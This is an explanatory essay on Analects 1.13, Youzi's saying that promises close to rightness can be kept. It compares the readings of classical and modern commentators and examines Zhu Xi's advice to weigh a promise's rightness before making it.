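# Youzi on trustworthiness and rightness: which promises can be kept (Analects 1.13)

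## What did Youzi say, and what do his words mean?

Analects 1.13 is a short saying by Youzi (有子, "Master You"), a disciple of Confucius, about when a person's word holds good. It is the thirteenth passage in the first of the twenty books of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings by Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his disciples. Youzi relates two virtues, trustworthiness (*xin*, 信) and rightness (*yi*, 義). Trustworthiness is above all the agreement of a person's words with their actions and character. Rightness means what is fitting or morally appropriate in the situation. On a long-standing reading, he means that people can keep a promise if it was close to right when they made it.

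In Chinese Text Project's *Xue Er*, an online edition of the first book, the saying has three clauses:

| Chinese | Pinyin | Plain translation |
|---|---|---|
| 有子曰 | Yǒuzǐ yuē | Master You said: |
| 信近於義，言可復也 | Xìn jìn yú yì, yán kě fù yě | When trustworthiness is close to rightness, one's words can be kept. |
| 恭近於禮，遠恥辱也 | Gōng jìn yú lǐ, yuǎn chǐrǔ yě | When respect is close to ritual, it keeps shame and disgrace far off. |
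| 因不失其親，亦可宗也 | Yīn bù shī qí qīn, yì kě zōng yě | When a person relies on those he ought to be close to, he can also look up to them. |

The clauses on trustworthiness and respect match almost word for word. Each has eight characters, which give a trait, the phrase "near to" (*jin yu*), a standard, and a result. Ritual (*li*, 禮) here includes sacrifices, court protocol, and everyday manners, all of which Confucius's school inherited from the Zhou dynasty. The Chinese has no word for "when", so the translator has to decide whether to add one. Scholars also dispute the verb *fu* (復), translated here as "kept", though they usually read it as "make good on".

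The clause on reliance and kin is much harder, and translators barely agree on what it is about. James Legge, whose Victorian translation the Chinese Text Project prints, read it as advice about whom to rely on. In *The Analects of Confucius*, Eno (2015) translates it as describing a man who does not depart from his father's way. Edward Slingerland's version, quoted in Lai's *Learning to Be Reliable* (2018), describes someone who never lets the two virtues out of sight. The clause on promises can be understood without settling this disagreement.

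### Youzi and the making of the *Analects*

The *Analects* has no single author. Its Chinese title, *Lunyu* (論語), means "collated conversations", and it has about five hundred separate passages. *至聖先師的道德垂訓* (招, 2021) quotes the historian Ban Gu (32–92), who wrote that the disciples each kept notes and pooled them after Confucius died. Modern scholars generally think the work took far longer, two to three centuries by Eno's estimate. Eno says that these scholars accept little if any of the book as a reliable record of Confucius's own words. He compares it to the Gospels, because in both, different branches of a school recorded their changing image of a founder. The oldest known manuscript of the full text comes from a grave closed in 55 BCE, more than four hundred years after Confucius's death.

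Youzi's name was You Ruo (有若). Eno gives his reconstructed dates as about 518 to 457 BCE, which would make him some thirty years younger than Confucius. According to early accounts, the disciples made him their new master after Confucius died because something in his bearing reminded them of Confucius, but he soon disappointed them and they left. He speaks three times in Book 1 and hardly appears in the rest of the *Analects*.

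Yet the writers of Book 1 call him "Master", the title they use for Confucius. Eno takes this as a sign that You Ruo's own students wrote those passages. According to 雪公 and 徐's *論語講要*, the Song dynasty (960–1279) scholar Cheng went further, holding that the students of You Ruo and of another disciple, Zeng Shen, recorded the whole *Analects*, since only those two disciples bear the title. Eno's inference is safer, because a few passages from You Ruo's circle are enough to account for the title, and a single editorial team is hard to reconcile with a text that grew over centuries. Eno also cautions that the title shows a disciple's later influence, not that the other disciples looked up to him while Confucius was alive.

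Analects 1.13 is therefore poor evidence for what Confucius himself thought about promises. Passages where he is the speaker are better evidence, though even those give the school's memory of him. The saying also may not be a doctrine that all early Confucians shared, since Eno finds traces of argument between viewpoints inside the book. In 1.6, for example, Confucius tells the young to be careful, trustworthy and caring, and to study if they have energy left over. In 1.7 the disciple Zixia replies, in effect, that a man who serves his parents and his lord and keeps his word with friends is already learned, whatever people say. Eno reads this reply as a gentle correction. But he also describes Book 1 as an introductory overview for disciples, so at least one branch of the school seems to have thought Youzi's saying worth teaching early.

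Two of Youzi's other sayings help a little in interpreting 1.13. In 1.2 he calls respect for parents and elders the root of *ren* (仁), the humaneness that is the central virtue of the *Analects*. In 1.12, immediately before this passage, he praises harmony in the practice of ritual but adds that harmony pursued for its own sake, without ritual to regulate it, will not do.

Youzi there subjects something good to a second standard. That is some reason to expect him to do the same in 1.13, though three sayings are a small sample of his thinking.

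### Trustworthiness (*xin*)

The character 信 joins "person" (人) and "speech" (言). *Courage to Trust* (Kang, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) cites a count by the philologist Yang Bojun, who found the word 38 times in the *Analects*, more often than the words for filial piety, rightness or loyalty. It means "trustworthy" or "credible" in 24 of those places, "to believe" or "to trust" in 11, and has unusual senses such as "really" in the other 3. "Trustworthy" is the sense that fits 1.13, where "words" (*yan*) appears in the same clause.

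In his best-known image of *xin* (2.22), Confucius compares a person without it to a carriage without a yoke strap or a cart without a yoke hook, and says he does not know what such a person could do. An animal cannot pull the vehicle, even if every other part is sound. The comparison suggests that *xin* connects a person to other people, and other passages support this. In 17.6, Confucius says that others entrust responsibilities to a trustworthy man. In 12.7, as Lai reads it, he ranks the people's trust in their government above food and arms.

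Analects 17.8 is less favourable to *xin*. Confucius lists for his disciple Zilu six things worth loving, and the flaw that comes from loving each without loving learning. For *xin* the flaw is harm to others. Eno notes that the word literally means "thievery", and suggests that a man who keeps his word however circumstances change may rob others of their welfare to avoid being accused of breaking a promise. Kang and colleagues instead take the danger to be that the lover of trust lays himself open to deception. The literal meaning favours Eno, since a thief harms other people rather than himself. Confucius gives a similar warning about respect in 8.2, where he says that a reverent person without ritual ends up burdened. The *Analects* therefore describes how each trait in Youzi's parallel clauses can go wrong, although what *xin* lacks is learning in 17.8 and rightness in 1.13. Scholars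 have long regarded Book 17 as one of the later and less authoritative books, so 17.8 may show the school reconsidering a virtue it had earlier praised without reserve.

Recent philosophers disagree about how far *xin* reaches beyond speech. Cecilia Wee ties it primarily to verbal commitments, and in *Xin, Trust, and Confucius' Ethics* (2011) she also argues that it does not quite coincide with "trust" as contemporary Western philosophers such as Baier discuss it. Karyn Lai prefers "reliability", by which she means acting consistently with one's commitments over time and in differing circumstances, and knowing how best to act in each. On her account, one kept promise therefore proves little, and a reliable person may even withdraw from an agreement when weightier moral considerations come up. In *Xin* (2020), Winnie Sung argues that the core of *xin* is a match between how people present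 themselves and how they are. Her evidence against a purely verbal reading includes 19.10, where a superior must be *xin* before he works the people hard, and where no particular promise is in play. That is a fair objection to Wee's account as a description of the whole *Analects*, but her narrower account fits 1.13 well because Youzi is talking about words and what becomes of them.

Lai reports that the translators Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who render *xin* as making good on one's word, say it requires the resources to follow through as well as good intentions. Lai also reports that another translator, Slingerland, calls *xin* a "minor virtue" that people can easily take too far.

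### Rightness (*yi*)

Eno explains that *yi* in its earliest uses meant that something looked appropriate, and a powerful leader might possess "awesome *yi*" in his outward bearing. The word later took on a moral sense. The English word "fitting" can similarly describe both clothes and conduct. Confucius says in 2.24 that to see what is right and not do it is to lack courage, and in 16.10 that the *junzi* (君子), the morally ideal person, thinks of what is right when he sees a chance of gain. In both passages, a person has to notice what is right in a situation and then hold to it despite fear or the chance of profit.

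Early Chinese thinkers disagreed about what made an act right. The Mohists, rivals of the Confucians, judged an act by its consequences for people's welfare, while the Confucians linked *yi* (rightness) closely to ritual. Youzi gives no test for whether a promise is "close to rightness", but given this link, someone in his school would probably have taken it to mean a promise that suited the speaker's place and obligations as well as doing some good.

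Confucius does put the two virtues in order elsewhere. In a saying from Book 15, as Kang and colleagues translate it, the noble man has rightness as his nature, practises it through ritual, shows it through humility and attains it through honest conduct (*xin*). Trustworthiness here is a means to rightness, so a person who had only trustworthiness would lack the end it serves.

### The commentators

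*Analects* 1.13 records Youzi's saying without a questioner or an occasion. Students in the early school had teachers to explain such sayings. Eno thinks early commentators preserved much of that teaching, and that without it later readers would find the *Analects* almost impossible to understand. But even the earliest of the four commentators who matter most for 1.13 wrote about seven centuries after Youzi's death.

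The oldest surviving commentary on the *Analects* is the *Collected Explanations* of He Yan, a third-century minister of the Wei dynasty. Huang Kan (488–545), a scholar of the Liang dynasty, wrote a later one. Xing Bing (932–1010) wrote his on the orders of a Song emperor and finished it in 1001. According to 𢎭 (2018), in *邢昺『論語㊟疏』とその特色*, Xing Bing expanded on He Yan and drew on Huang Kan and many other predecessors, so the three do not count as independent sources when they agree. 王孫 (2020), in *北宋初朞における「㊟疏の學」*, describes Xing Bing's book as an official state commentary from the period of transition between the older scholarship that explained words and the philosophical learning of the Song and Ming dynasties.

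Zhu Xi (1130–1200) was the great figure of that philosophical learning. His main work was a commentary on the Four Books, a set of Confucian classics that includes the *Analects*. His school's teachings became state doctrine under the Yuan and Ming dynasties (青木 2017, *南宋末における『論語集注』学而篇「孝弟也者、其為仁之本与」章解釈*).

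## Does the saying set a condition on promises, or only compare two virtues?

Commentators on the first clause of 1.13 disagree about the verb *fu* (復) and about whether Youzi is setting a condition at all. The verb's basic meaning is "to return". A Chinese–English edition of the *Analects* illustrates it with a line from the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual: nothing goes away without coming back. Scholars have taken *fu* in 1.13 to mean roughly what English speakers mean by going back to one's words (carrying them out), going back over them (repeating or checking them), or going back on them (breaking them).

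### The three readings

On the conditional reading, *fu* means "carry out", and people can carry out their words when what they promised was close to rightness. Zhu Xi glossed the verb as *jian yan* (踐言), literally "to tread one's words", and Yang Bojun adopted his gloss in a widely used modern edition. Legge reads the saying this way too, translating it to mean that "what is spoken can be made good" when people make agreements "according to what is right". He settles several things that the Chinese leaves open by adding the "when", narrowing *xin* from a trait of character to an agreement, and changing "close to" into "according to".

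On the comparative reading, Youzi describes how trustworthiness resembles rightness. The reading goes back to a brief third-century note by He Yan, who writes that trustworthiness is not rightness, but Youzi calls it close to rightness because its words can be *fanfu* (反覆). That word can mean "again and again" or "fickle". Xing Bing took it in the favourable sense: one can go over a trustworthy person's words again and find no deceit, and in that respect they resemble rightness even when they fall short of it. The modern translator Eno writes, "Trustworthiness is close to righteousness: one's words are tested true." He gives no argument for this rendering, and he warns in his introduction that his interpretations are his own and sometimes depart from the consensus.

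Huang Kan, writing between He Yan and Xing Bing, draws on both readings. He glosses *fu* as "verify", which fits the reading of the saying as a comparison, but his example is Wei Sheng, who drowned keeping an appointment. Wei Sheng was trustworthy without doing what was fitting. The example makes sense only if some trustworthiness is close to rightness and some is not, so Huang Kan must have understood the clause as a condition.

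On the reversal reading, a person may take back their words because trustworthiness is not rightness. Sun Xiaochun is its modern defender, and Yang Liu'an and Yang Fengbin (2021) wrote *“言可复也”究竟谓何* ("What does *yan ke fu* really mean?") to refute him. By their account, Sun accepts He Yan's statement that trustworthiness is not rightness, takes *fanfu* to mean changing what one has said, and concludes that Yang Bojun's edition is wrong about the clause.

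| Reading | Sense of *fu* | Translation | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | carry out | When trustworthiness is close to rightness, one's words can be kept. | Zhu Xi, Legge, Yang Bojun |
| Comparative | repeat or check | Trustworthiness is close to rightness, because its words bear checking. | Xing Bing, Eno |
| Reversal | take back | Trustworthiness is only close to rightness, so one's words may be taken back. | Sun Xiaochun |

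He Yan is missing from the table because two of the readings claim him, and his note is short enough to allow both.

Sun can support his reading with the age of He Yan's commentary and the root sense of the verb. The reading also gives Youzi a view that a Confucian could well hold, as the warning about *xin* in 17.8 and Lai's account of reliability both suggest. If the school did think this way, we might expect it to say somewhere that a person need not always keep their word.

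However, the age of He Yan's commentary is weaker evidence than it seems. Kojima Tsuyoshi's *『論語』の解釈変更*, which compares the old commentaries with Zhu Xi's on nine passages, gives an example from a verse about a flowering tree in Book 9. Zhu Xi, writing in the twelfth century, took a character usually read as "one-sided" to mean "fluttering". Archaeologists later recovered at Dunhuang a lost commentary by Zheng Xuan (127–200) that explains the character the same way. Zhu Xi could not have seen this commentary, but his reading matches one older than He Yan's.

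Xing Bing's agreement adds little weight either, since he was expanding on He Yan. In 1.2, for example, He Yan took "superiors" to mean anyone above oneself, while Huang Kan limited the word to rulers and parents. 𢎭 shows that Xing Bing rejected Huang Kan's view by name because it contradicted He Yan's note. Xing Bing did sometimes depart from He Yan, as in the saying about "warming up the old" (2.11), where he dropped He Yan's gloss in favour of one that Huang Kan had recorded.

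### The evidence for "carry out"

The better evidence is how other early writers used the phrase *fuyan* (復言), "to *fu* one's words". It appears in the *Zuo zhuan* (左傳), a narrative history of the states of Confucius's era and the centuries before it. Yang Bojun and Sun rely on the same two passages there, under the years 651 and 479 BCE, but draw opposite conclusions.

In the passage for 651 BCE, a minister about to die for a promise to his late ruler asks whether he can want to *fuyan* and still cherish his life (能欲復言而愛身乎). Yang and Yang collected other sentences with the same frame, "can one want to … and yet …?", and found that it always pairs something admirable with something that is not. Here the minister treats clinging to life as unworthy, so *fuyan* must be the admirable part. The context leads to the same conclusion. If *fuyan* meant going back on his word, the minister would have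 no dilemma, because he could have saved himself by breaking the promise.

A second account of the same speech makes the case much stronger. The *Guoyu* (國語, "Discourses of the States"), another early collection of historical narratives, also reports the minister's question, but with the ordinary verb *xing* (行), "to carry out". There he asks how he can want to carry out his words and also cherish his life. If Sun's sense of *fuyan* were right, the two books would give the same man's question opposite meanings, although in both he weighs his words against his life. Of the five arguments that Yang and Yang offer, this is the hardest to answer, and it does not depend on any later commentator.

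Yang and Yang also discuss a paraphrase by Kong Yingda (574–648), the Tang scholar whose explanation of the *Zuo zhuan* became standard. Kong says the minister wants his earlier words to be something he can *fanfu* and carry out. Yang and Yang argue that *fanfu* means "repeatedly" here because it modifies another verb. It means "fickle", the sense that might seem to support Sun, only as a predicate or an object. They conclude that Kong had in mind a man who acts on his words again and again.

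This rule is awkward for the comparative reading. In He Yan's note *fanfu* is itself the predicate, so under the rule he was talking about words that a person can reverse, as Sun believes. Xing Bing, in his gentler explanation, would then be correcting the note rather than reporting what it meant. Yang and Yang object that no early usage supports the interpretation Sun takes from He Yan, but they do not claim that He Yan agrees with them.

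A list of flawed virtues from the southern state of Chu, recorded in the *Guoyu*, also suggests that *fuyan* means carrying out one's words rather than going back on them. The speaker mentions a person who will *fuyan* without taking thought for himself, one who loves without planning for the long term, and one who is straightforward without considering the consequences. He calls such traits flowers that bear no fruit. Love and straightforwardness are attractive qualities that something else spoils, and by the pattern of the list *fuyan* should be one too. Carrying out one's words fits that description, while going back on them would be a fault from the start.

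The *Zuo zhuan* passage for 479 BCE suggests that *fuyan* means keeping one's word literally, rather than going back on it, which is Sun's reading. A speaker there criticises a nobleman who is fond of *fuyan* and is gathering men willing to die for him. He says that *fuyan* is not *xin* (復言非信也), which would be a natural remark on Sun's reading: "Going back on one's word is not trustworthiness." But he goes straight on to say that being set on death is not courage. Readiness to die resembles courage but can fall short of it. The parallel implies that *fuyan* is related to trustworthiness in the same way, which is true of literal promise-keeping but hardly true of promise-breaking.

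The remaining dispute is over "close to" (*jin yu*, 近於). Sun needs the phrase to imply "and therefore not", so that Youzi is separating trustworthiness from rightness. Yang and Yang surveyed its use in texts from before the Qin unification of 221 BCE and concluded that it expresses similarity without any hint of denial. This is probably the most debatable of their points. In 13.27, Confucius says that firmness, resolution, plainness and slowness of speech are close to humaneness, and most readers will take him to mean that a plain, slow-spoken man is not yet fully humane. That passage lacks the particle *yu*, but the idea is the same. Even if Sun is right about the implication, two things can differ without conflicting, so the difference between trustworthiness and rightness does not by itself show anything about taking words back.

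Yang and Yang conclude that when old glosses disagree with one another, or with the way early writers used a phrase, usage should decide. Yang Fengbin has applied a similar method to the whole *Analects* in his own edition. An article describing it in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) starts from the linguist Wang Li's remark that ten scholars who studied the same difficult ancient text in isolation might come up with ten different results. The proposed solution is to establish the literal meaning from the language alone and leave the philosophy for a separate step. Otherwise scholars reason in a circle, using the philosophy to interpret the words and then citing the words as proof of it.

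This is a fair criticism of some arguments for the reversal reading. Even if Confucians ought to have allowed for broken promises, that is no evidence that Youzi was allowing for them in this sentence. The linguistic method is also limited here, because *fuyan* is rare and the case rests on a handful of passages. But those passages agree, and the *Guoyu* has what is nearly a translation of one of them, so the right reading is very likely "carry out" rather than "take back."

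### Condition or comparison?

Someone could accept everything that Yang and Yang say about *fu* and still deny that Youzi was setting a condition on promises. "Carry out" also fits a comparison: trustworthiness is close to rightness, in that a trustworthy person's words can be carried out. The choice between these readings depends on how the two halves of the clause connect.

Grammar gives some support to reading the saying as a comparison. Book 1 sometimes marks a condition with the word *ze* (則), "then", as in 1.8, where Confucius says that if a *junzi* is not serious, he will not be held in awe. Youzi uses no such word. On the most straightforward reading, his first four characters state that trustworthiness is close to rightness, just as 13.27 states that firmness is close to humaneness.

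But classical Chinese often leaves "if" and "then" for the reader to supply. In 2.3, Confucius says that if one guides the people with policies and keeps them in line with punishments, the people will evade the punishments and have no shame. Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "if", and a translator who reads the passage as a plain report of what rulers do will miss its point. So the lack of a connective in 1.13 is compatible with either reading.

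The rest of Youzi's saying supports reading the clause on promises as a condition. The third part, the obscure one about reliance and kin, doesn't contain "close to" and can hardly be a comparison. It describes a way of behaving and then its result, which is introduced by *ke* (可), "can", the same word used in the clause on promises. Eno himself translates this part as what a person must do to be revered, so his version has two comparisons followed by a condition. It is simpler to read all three parts as conditions.

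The comparative reading also works poorly as an explanation. If Youzi is explaining why trustworthiness resembles rightness, then the possibility of carrying out one's words should be something the two have in common. But a man can carry out a promise to take part in a robbery, and doing so does not make the promise resemble rightness. Taking *fuyan* to mean checking one's words works slightly better, since honest words and right conduct both survive scrutiny, but the early uses of the term do not support that sense. Reading the clause as a condition avoids the problem, because closeness to rightness is then a feature of some promises, and those promises can be kept as a result.

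Warnings elsewhere in the *Analects* also fit the conditional reading. If reverence always prevented shame, Confucius would have had less reason to warn about reverence in 8.2. Eno's version is still possible, because one saying can praise a virtue in general while others note its failures. Under the method described in 文汇报, a similarity of ideas would also not count for much. But the structure of Youzi's own saying supports the conditional reading too, so that reading is more probable.

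Old and new commentaries not unusually differ in this way. Kojima discusses an example in Analects 3.8, a four-character remark about painting. The older commentators took it to mean that the painter adds white last, to set off the other colours. Zhu Xi took it to mean that the painter starts with a white ground and puts the colours on it. The characters are the same in both readings, but Zhu Xi's reverses the order of work and, with it, the lesson about ritual that commentators drew from the remark. The sentence in 1.13 has so few connecting words that it too can probably be read in more than one way, and commentators are likely to choose a reading partly by what they already believe.

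### "Can be kept if" and "worth keeping only if"

Suppose that Youzi does set a condition. It is easy to hear more in it than he said, because three different claims lie close together:

- If a promise is close to rightness, a person can keep it.
- A person can keep a promise only if it is close to rightness.
- A promise is worth keeping only if it is close to rightness.

Youzi says that a promise can be kept if it is close to rightness. It does not follow that a promise can be kept only if it is close to rightness, just as rain makes a road wet but a wet road does not prove that it has rained. The second claim is also false if "can" simply means "is able to". Someone who has promised a friend to lie to a magistrate can go to the court and lie. The nobleman of 479 BCE was evidently quite able to keep his word (*fuyan*), which was what worried his critic.

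Youzi's own statement is also hard to defend if it is only about ability, because people sometimes fail to keep promises that are entirely right. A man who has promised to repay a debt may be robbed on the road and left unable to pay. Youzi can hardly have meant that bad luck never prevents people from keeping good promises.

The word *ke* can resolve this problem, because it covers acceptability as well as ability. In 1.15 the disciple Zigong asks about people who are poor without flattering and rich without arrogance, and Confucius answers *ke ye* (可也), which Eno translates as "That's fine". If *ke* has some of this sense in 1.13, Youzi means that a person can keep a promise close to rightness without having to do wrong, though thieves and floods may still prevent him from keeping it. This seems the best way to understand the conditional reading, since it makes the statement true and gives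 Youzi a reason to care about it.

The third claim, about what is worth keeping, goes further. Huang Kan makes it when he says of trustworthiness like Wei Sheng's that its words are not worth verifying. Many readers will agree with him, and the saying may encourage them to, because people who mention a condition usually think the outcome depends on it. If you are told that you can get a seat if you come before noon, you will suspect that latecomers have to stand. In the same way, Youzi's hearers would have gathered that a promise far from rightness is likely to cause trouble. The promiser may have to do something wrong to keep his word, may find that he cannot bring himself to keep it, or may keep it and regret it. Youzi does not say which of these he has in mind, or that the promiser should then consider himself free of the promise.

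The difference between the strong principle and Youzi's words matters because some promises with little rightness in them still give other people a claim on the person who made them. Suppose a man, to show off, promises to carry his neighbour's grain to market on a day when his own father needs him at home. The neighbour then turns down another offer of help and will lose the sale if nobody comes. On the strong principle, the promise was never worth keeping, so the man may stay at home. Youzi suggests only that the man should not be surprised to find himself in difficulty, which does not give him permission to break the promise. A defender of the strong principle could answer that the neighbour's reliance now makes keeping the promise right. That may be so, but then the promise's rightness has changed since it was made, and the principle needs a rule about when to judge it, which Youzi does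 not supply.

### What "close to" allows

If Youzi had said that people can keep their word when trustworthiness is the same as rightness, rather than close to it, the condition would have been clearer and much harder to meet.

If a promise had to be identical to what rightness already requires, most ordinary promises would fail. When two friends agree to meet at the east gate at noon, rightness did not require that place or time before they spoke, though the appointment is harmless, perhaps kind, and suits their friendship. The only promises left would be promises to do what one already had to do, such as a son's promise to look after his parents, and these add little to the duty. "Close to" also allows promises that create a new obligation, which are the ones people mainly use to arrange their lives.

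It also allows for ignorance of the future. A farmer who promises in spring to help with a neighbour's harvest cannot know whether someone in his own family will be ill by autumn. But he can tell that helping a neighbour is the sort of thing a person in his place ought to do, so he can judge in spring that his promise is close to right. If the test were whether keeping the promise will be exactly right on the day, he could never pass it in advance.

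The parallel clause on respect allows a similar tolerance. Zhou ritual was detailed, and a visitor to an unfamiliar court might bow at the wrong moment and still avoid disgrace. Youzi required respect to be close to ritual, but he did not require perfection to avoid shame. Closeness does not rule out a perfect match either. If Yang and Yang are right that *jin yu* does not imply "not", then a promise that is wholly right also satisfies Youzi's condition, and "close" means "at least close".

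Youzi does not say how far from rightness a promise may be before a person can no longer safely keep it. Somebody who wants to make a doubtful promise can always tell himself that it is near enough, and a promise to do a small wrong for a large good may seem to qualify. Legge's "according to what is right" closes this loophole and may be better advice, but it is a worse translation than the looser wording because it sets a stricter standard than Youzi did.

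### Avoiding a promise and breaking one

The conditional reading, unlike the comparative one, concerns the moment before speaking, when a promise can still be changed or withheld. Someone who thinks a promise is far from rightness has a reason not to make it, because he may later have to choose between doing wrong and breaking his word. Zhu Xi drew similar practical advice from the clause. But the condition does not tell a person who has ignored it what to do next. Youzi supports the judgement that the promise should not have been made, but not the separate judgement that it should now be broken.

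Reading the saying as a comparison gives even less guidance. Youzi would then be praising people whose words stand up to examination and explaining why he does not go so far as to call them right. Someone about to make a promise could infer that keeping one's word is not the whole of morality, but he would not learn which promises to refuse. If his promise later conflicted with his duty, the comparison alone would not tell him which to follow, although the name of the higher standard, "rightness", hints at an answer.

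Sun's reading is the only one on which Youzi speaks directly about breaking promises, and he allows it. Avoiding wrongful promises then becomes less urgent, since a person who makes one may break it. The permission would still need limits. If people may take back their word whenever they judge that keeping it would be wrong, those who depend on them are depending on that later judgement, and have much less assurance than they thought. The early uses of *fuyan* make it unlikely that Youzi meant to grant this permission, but they are evidence only about the meaning of his sentence. A Confucian who wanted to justify breaking a wrongful promise could still look for support in other texts.

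## Why weigh rightness before promising rather than after?

Zhu Xi took Youzi's words about promises as advice on timing. In his note on 1.13, he explains *xin* as an agreement between people (*yuexin*, 約信) and *yi* as what is fitting in the matter at hand. He writes that if an agreement accords with what is fitting, the person who makes it will certainly be able to keep it. From the whole saying he concludes that people should be careful at the start and think of the end (謹之於始而慮其所終) in what they say, what they do and whom they deal with. He warns that those who drift along carelessly will have more regrets than they can bear.

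This is stricter than what Youzi said, because Zhu Xi has changed "close to" to "accords with" and "can" to "certainly can". Legge's "according to what is right" probably comes from Zhu Xi's wording, since he relied heavily on Zhu Xi's commentary. But Zhu Xi does not explain in the note why a person could not make a careless promise today and sort it out tomorrow.

Zhu Xi gave this explanation in conversation, and his students took notes. The editor Li Jingde arranged their notes by topic in the *Zhuzi yulei* (朱子語類, "Classified Conversations of Master Zhu"), which he finished in 1270, seventy years after Zhu Xi's death. The wording is therefore partly the students', but the argument about 1.13, in chapter 22, is clear enough. Zhu Xi says that before people agree to something, they should weigh whether it is right, and speak only if it is. He then imagines a man who agrees in a muddle and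 says the next day that the thing is wrong and he won't do it. The man is untrustworthy if he breaks his word, but he does wrong if he keeps it. Zhu Xi blames this on his failure to weigh the matter first.

Chinese children later learned the same argument in verse. The *Dizigui* (弟子規), a primer in three-character lines by the Qing-dynasty teacher Li Yuxiu, has a chapter on *xin*, which Jennifer Lin's *Standards for Students* explains word by word in English. Li warns against lightly promising to do something that is not fitting, because anyone who does so will be wrong whether they go ahead or back out (事非宜,勿輕諾,苟輕諾,進退錯).

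### The argument in steps

Zhu Xi wants people to apply the rightness test before they promise, by asking whether the promised act would be right. His case for asking this early has five premises.

1. If the promised act is wrong, a speaker who keeps the promise does something that is not right.
2. If the speaker drops the promise, he is not trustworthy.
3. Once he has promised, he must either keep the promise or drop it.
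4. Before he promised, he could have declined without failing in either virtue.
5. If he had weighed the act then, he would have seen that it was wrong.

The first three premises imply that the speaker will fall short in one virtue or the other, whatever he does. The remaining two imply that he went wrong when he spoke without thinking.

Suppose a friend calls and, before telling you his account of the previous evening, asks you to promise to vouch for it. You like him, so you say yes. He then explains that he wants you to say he was at your house until midnight. In fact he went home at nine, and at ten somebody broke into the shop where he works. His employer will call you in the morning.

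### Keeping the promise or dropping it

If you tell the employer that your friend was with you at ten, you lie to a man who has just lost his stock, and you may be shielding the thief. Keeping the promise seems clearly wrong here.

It is easier to deny when the wrong is small. Your friend might want you to tell his wife that he was with you, when he actually spent the evening planning a surprise party for her. A fib like that needs some excuse, and your promise, together with the plans he has based on it, may be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that the duties to keep promises and to prevent harm can conflict, and that it is far from clear that either should always take priority. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who goes mad and then asks for it back, and preventing harm plainly comes first. But as the philosopher W.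 D. Ross observed in 1930, the harm may be mild and the promise very important.

The first premise therefore holds only for acts that are still wrong even when the promise counts in their favour. This gives a further reason to weigh early, which Zhu Xi does not mention. Before you promise, the party is the only reason to fib. Afterwards your word is a reason too, and it may make a slightly shabby act the best one open to you. If you wait until then to weigh the act, you will be counting a promise you made carelessly in its favour.

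Suppose you ring your friend back and refuse to lie about the burglary. You have broken your word, but it isn't obvious that you have done anything wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for situations in which a person will actually do wrong, and not just violate some obligation, whatever he does. By that standard you are probably not in a dilemma, because refusing to lie is what you ought to do even though it violates an obligation to your friend.

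Li Yuxiu's verse would then be too harsh, since he calls both courses wrong. Zhu Xi's version avoids this problem because he uses a different word for each failure. He says the man who breaks the promise is not trustworthy, which can be true of someone who is doing the right thing.

Even so, some Confucian material challenges the second premise, that dropping a promise always shows a lack of trustworthiness. Karyn Lai argues that a reliable person may withdraw from an agreement when weightier moral considerations arise. *When promises align with what is right, words can be fulfilled*, an online essay on 1.13, describes how Confucius dropped a covenant that people at Pu had forced on him. If Confucius could do that and remain trustworthy, the premise is false as a universal claim.

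Neither example helps you much, however. Nobody forced you to say yes on the telephone, and the consideration that now outweighs your promise was already part of your friend's story when you agreed not to ask for it. He may have given your name to his employer because you said yes. He can fairly complain that he could not rely on your word, even if he was wrong to ask for it and you are right to take it back. Zhu Xi's description of the person who drops a promise is therefore accurate when the promise was made freely and carelessly.

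He does overlook that your friend could release you from the promise, and then you would neither lie nor break your word. People often release each other from ordinary promises, so the choice between keeping and breaking one is less stark than the third premise implies. But the release is up to your friend, and if he needs an alibi, he is unlikely to grant it. Before you promised, you could have avoided the problem without his permission.

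Whether to keep such a promise once it is made is a separate question, and some moralists leave little room for debate. *Trust*, a tract by the founder of a Chinese moral society, advises readers not to agree lightly to things they ought not to do or cannot do, and adds that once they agree, they must carry out their words. Anyone who accepts that last rule can avoid being bound to a bad promise only by weighing it beforehand. Zhu Xi's argument requires only the weaker premise that breaking such a promise does some harm.

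### The price of saying no

Declining to promise can also do harm. In *On "Trust and Being True"*, Whalen Lai (2010) presents *xin* as a virtue basic to friendship that took root among social equals. A servant had to prove himself trustworthy to his master, who did not have to do the same in return, whereas friends expect it of each other. Your friend could say that if you really trusted him, you would have said yes before hearing the story. On this view, hesitating is a failure of the *xin* you are trying to protect.

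This would be a strong complaint if he wanted something only from you, such as a loan or a bed for the night. But he wants you to tell the employer that something is true, and you can live up to those words only if they are true. The employer will listen to you because he assumes you know where your friend was. Just before his lines on promising, Li Yuxiu tells children not to speak lightly of what they have not truly seen, or pass on what they do not know for certain. If you promise to vouch for a story you have not heard, you ignore his advice on both promising and speaking.

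You could instead have said "Tell me first". Or you could have made a smaller promise on the spot, to tell anyone who asks what you saw. That promise is close to rightness whatever your friend's story is. It may disappoint him, but only if he wanted you to say something other than what you saw.

A more general worry is that if people have to weigh every promise, they may make fewer of them, leaving everyone who needs some assurance about the future worse off. A farmer who takes a day to consider each request for help at harvest is not much use to his neighbours. Zhu Xi can reply that most promises take only a moment to weigh, because nothing about them is doubtful. He also tells people to speak when the matter is right, so his advice covers promises they ought to make as well as those they ought to refuse.

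The argument from the two-sided failure supports only the refusals, so it is less balanced than Zhu Xi's advice. Someone who never promises anything never faces a conflict between trustworthiness and rightness, and none of the five premises gives him a reason to change. Yet a friend who could truthfully clear you but will not commit himself to doing so is hardly prudent. To criticise such a person, Zhu Xi would have to look elsewhere in the *Analects*, to 2.22, which compares a person without *xin* to a cart without its yoke hook, or to 2.24, which calls it a lack of courage to see what is right and not do it.

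### What the speaker could not have known

The fifth premise, that weighing the act would have shown it to be wrong, is the weakest. Zhu Xi chose an example in which it is true. The man agrees while muddled and refuses the next day, and nothing happens in between except that he thinks about it.

Weighing a promise beforehand does not always prevent this conflict. Suppose a man considers lending a friend his cart, rightly finds nothing wrong with it, and promises to do so. The next morning he needs the cart to take a sick child to the doctor. He now faces the same two-sided failure. If he lends the cart, the child may suffer, and if he keeps it, he leaves his friend stranded after giving his word. Failing to weigh a promise first, which Zhu Xi identifies as the cause, is therefore not the only way people come to be caught between their word and what is right, though it is probably the most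 common.

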